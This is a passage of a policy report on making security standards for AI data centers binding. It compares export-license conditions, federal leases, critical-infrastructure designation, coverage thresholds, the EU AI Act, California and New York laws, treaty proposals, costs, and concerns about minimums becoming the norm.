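The US can use export licenses to set security conditions for data centers in other countries, where its building inspectors have no authority. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required sites receiving large exports of AI chips to meet security conditions. The Trump administration announced in May that it would rescind the rule, before companies had to comply. Under a future version, the government would have the most leverage before the chips ship. Afterward, it could still refuse to license replacements and upgrades for operators that broke their commitments.

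A federal agency can make a security standard binding on developers that lease its land. In July 2025, the Energy Department selected four of its sites for AI data centers, including Idaho National Laboratory and land at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. It could write guard, enclosure and inspection requirements into the leases. A developer that disliked the terms could build on private land, so leases are better suited to a pilot project than to a national baseline.

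Designating AI data centers as critical infrastructure would not by itself make security standards binding. The American Security Project wants them to become the 17th critical-infrastructure sector, with CISA in charge. SC Media's *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure* (2026) describes a similar proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation for the whole AI sector. Designation would make one agency responsible for analyzing threats and helping companies. But chemicals are already a designated sector with CISA in charge, and CISA has had no power to make a chemical plant fix its alarms since CFATS lapsed.

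Designation could still lead to a duty to report attacks. A 2022 law known as CIRCIA will require certain companies in critical-infrastructure sectors to report major cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours. Mondaq's *Scope Issues For Cos. To Consider Ahead Of Cyber Rules* explains that the boundaries between sectors are unclear, although CISA expects its rule implementing the law to cover more than 300,000 organizations. IAPS wants the rule to cover AI data centers. CISA sent the final rule for White House review in October 2026, a year after the deadline for publishing it, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *CISA Sends CIRCIA Reporting Final Rule to OMB* (2026).

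Other federal rules already affect data centers but don't set a security baseline. WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026) lists government review of foreign investment, Justice Department rules on data, and export controls. These rules can keep a foreign adversary from buying into a site, but they don't require the site to have guards.

### Choosing which sites to cover

A rule also needs a threshold. It could depend on the computing used to train a model, the electricity a site draws, or what the model can do. The table applies each type of threshold to three invented sites. The 100-megawatt threshold comes from a July 2025 executive order that speeds up permits for large data centers.

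| Site | Compute: holds a model trained with over 10²⁶ calculations | Power: draws over 100 megawatts | Capability: holds a model with dangerous hacking skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training campus with 100,000 accelerators, 150 megawatts | Covered, after about a month of training | Covered | Covered, once tests reveal the skills |
| Server room with 16 accelerators and a copy of the finished model | Covered | Exempt | Covered |
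| Weather-forecasting center, 120 megawatts | Exempt | Covered | Exempt |

A rule based on power use would miss the server room, which uses less electricity than a small office building, even though a thief could steal the same model weights there as from the campus. The rule would also impose requirements for protecting model weights on the weather center, which has none.

Compute is a better guide to where valuable models are, and a company can estimate it before training starts. The rule should count planned training, or the campus would be exempt for the first month. The threshold also becomes outdated as training methods improve. If the compute needed keeps halving every eight months, in two years a developer could match a model trained today with 10²⁶ operations using an eighth as many, well below the threshold.

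A model's capability is the criterion most closely tied to the danger, but nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. A company might also avoid running a test that would bring it under the rule.

These tests would work best at different stages. Power is known when a company applies for a grid connection, so it could trigger requirements for enclosure and protected cables, which are expensive to add later. Planned compute could trigger the rules on staff and networks before training begins. Capability tests could then extend the rules to smaller models that turn out to be dangerous. Once a model is covered, the duties should apply at every site that holds a copy of its weights, including the server room.

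### What the law already requires

The EU's AI Act comes closest to a binding security duty for facilities. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must provide "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for both the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The duty began on August 2, 2025, but developers have until August 2, 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before it began. The European Commission gained the power to enforce the duty on August 2, 2026. The EU's recent postponement of its rules for high-risk AI systems does not change these dates. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

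The Act doesn't define "adequate", but a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025 gives more detail. Companies that sign it must name the attackers they plan to stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders. Its measures include a register of every device that holds unreleased weights, limits on physical access to data centers, background checks and red teaming. Each company decides whether its plans also have to account for a hostile state. Companies that don't sign must show they comply in some other way.

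The EU duty can apply to a campus in Texas if the developer sells the model in Europe. It might not apply to a model that a company trains and uses only internally in the United States. Companies that run data centers in the EU may also have to manage cyber risks and report incidents under a separate law, NIS2, according to Mondaq's *Why Data Centers Are High-value Targets For Cyber Attacks*.

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, relies on disclosure, so a company with weak security can comply by describing it accurately. The law applies in full to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have used more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model. They must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from theft and tampering. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a company's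 failure to follow its own framework.

SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The theft of model weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury, so a developer would not have to report that a foreign intelligence service had copied its best model if no one was hurt.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and broadly follows California's approach. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee the law. Neither state requires guards, tripwires or a bandwidth cap.

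The federal government has made plans but has not imposed a comparable duty. The AI Action Plan called for data center standards in July 2025, in a section on military and intelligence use. The American Security Project noted in June 2026 that the standards had not appeared, and the draft guidance that NIST published a month later is voluntary for private companies. If the plan leads to binding rules, they will most likely come through government contracts, which would leave out the same training campuses that other procurement rules do.

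### International agreements

National rules don't cover data centers in other countries, so a developer could move its most sensitive work to a country with weaker requirements. *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, includes monitored data centers in its international approach to AI. A draft treaty published in November 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit research group, goes much further than a security baseline. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations and require owners to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 accelerators in a monitored facility.

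Those limits are very low by current standards. A campus with 100,000 H100s running at 40 percent of their top speed would reach 10²⁴ calculations in about seven hours. Sixteen H100s fit in two ordinary servers, so inspectors would have to find and watch a huge number of small sites as well as the large campuses. The draft is meant to prevent superintelligence, while a security baseline lets companies build powerful models as long as they protect them.

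A treaty limiting AI training would need good security at every monitored site, because the limit would be less effective if a country could steal a finished model. A more modest agreement might be easier to reach. Governments could accept the same security baseline for large campuses and recognize each other's inspections, as European authorities do with hacking tests at banks. Allies could do this fairly soon, but rivals would probably refuse to rely on each other's inspectors.

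### Cost and delay

The best cost argument against a binding standard is that a company would have to spend the money even if no one ever attacked it. A fixed list of measures could also force a company to buy shielding for a data hall that mainly needs better control of its suppliers. Mitch and colleagues accept that a law would impose the highest costs of their four options.

The costs look manageable for the largest companies. The American Security Project estimates that by 2030 the United States needs an extra $2 billion for cyber and physical defenses at AI data centers, and at least $500 billion for more computing capacity. The defenses would add 0.4 percent to that $500 billion. SL5 would cost much more than these defenses, and it would also limit how researchers work, which may be a greater burden than the money.

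Delay is a more serious worry. FedRAMP approvals took so long that some agencies used cloud services without approval. If an AI regulator worked as slowly as CFATS did in its early years and companies needed its permission to train, US frontier research would stop. According to Reason, US commercial drone companies faced years of approvals and paperwork, while lighter rules helped China dominate the market.

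The chemical program suggests a way around this. Plants kept operating while they waited for approval of their plans, so the backlog left security gaps but didn't halt production. An AI law could let a campus operate under a few simple interim rules and set a deadline for the regulator to respond. The comparison with drones also leaves out theft, which matters because a permissive rule helps US companies stay ahead only if their rivals can't copy the results.

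### Small companies

Security rules often favor large companies. Chemistry World's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards’ expiry means rules will not be enforced* reports that Paul made this argument about CFATS, saying that big businesses can afford compliance officers. The case studies partly support him. Small medical practices struggled to complete the risk assessments that HIPAA requires, and many companies with fewer than 50 employees say that security rules discourage them from defense work.

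A company that can pay hundreds of millions of dollars to train a frontier model can afford a security team. A smaller developer could rent space in a campus that already complies, but this would give the few cloud companies with compliant campuses more power over their customers, some of which are also their competitors. A regulator could reduce this problem by requiring those companies to offer secure space on equal terms, and by exempting developers whose models fall below the threshold.

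Paul would rather rely on insurance. In a 2023 speech quoted in ICIS's *No end in sight for lapse of US chemical anti-terrorism program* (2024), he said that companies had to insure their plants before the government got involved. An insurer has good reason to demand sprinklers in a building it might have to replace, but much less reason to demand protection for model weights, because the company still has its model after a theft and most of the harm may fall on people outside the insurance contract.

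### When the minimum becomes the norm

Adam Thierer, the R Street Institute fellow who opposes the AI Kill Switch Act, fears that companies would do only what the law requires. In Reason, he called the result "a sort of false baseline of safety", and the same argument applies to data centers. If the law requires a guard response within five minutes, a company that could respond in three has no legal reason to pay for the faster response, and its executives can tell the public that the site meets the federal standard. A security expert whom Mitch and colleagues interviewed similarly warned that organizations may treat compliance as a checklist and assume they are secure once they have completed it.

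An outdated checklist makes this worse. Federal auditors found in 2020 that the government hadn't updated its cybersecurity guidance for CFATS in more than a decade. If an AI standard went that long without an update, a company could comply fully and still be vulnerable to attacks developed since the last update.

The best reply to Thierer comes from the experience of defense contractors and health organizations. Many of them were well below the minimum before auditors began checking, so independent verification could improve security a lot at the weakest ones. That benefit is especially valuable in AI if several companies have similarly capable models, because a thief can choose the least protected one. The case studies provide much less evidence about whether a minimum holds back the companies with the strongest security, so Thierer could still be right about them.

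A regulator can give companies a reason to exceed the minimum. It could certify sites at several levels, as NIST does for encryption devices, and let agencies, insurers and large customers ask for a higher level than the law requires. It could also require specific results instead of fixed measures, and update those requirements every year as new attacks appear.

Anthropic went beyond its legal duties when it delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January 2027, to improve security and alignment. Chief executive Dario Amodei announced the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, 2026. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Leaving 100,000 accelerators idle for six weeks at $2 an hour each would cost about $200 million, but much of Anthropic's hardware can stay in use because its smaller-scale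 research continues. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the pause would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by only two to three days.

The delay is evidence that a leading company will sometimes put security ahead of speed without a legal order. It can't settle Thierer's objection, because US law doesn't yet set a minimum for AI facilities that Anthropic could have stopped at. Anthropic alone also decides when its security is good enough to resume, and its competitors can keep training in the meantime. Under a binding baseline, a regulator would make that decision, and every frontier developer would have to meet the same standard before starting its next large training run.
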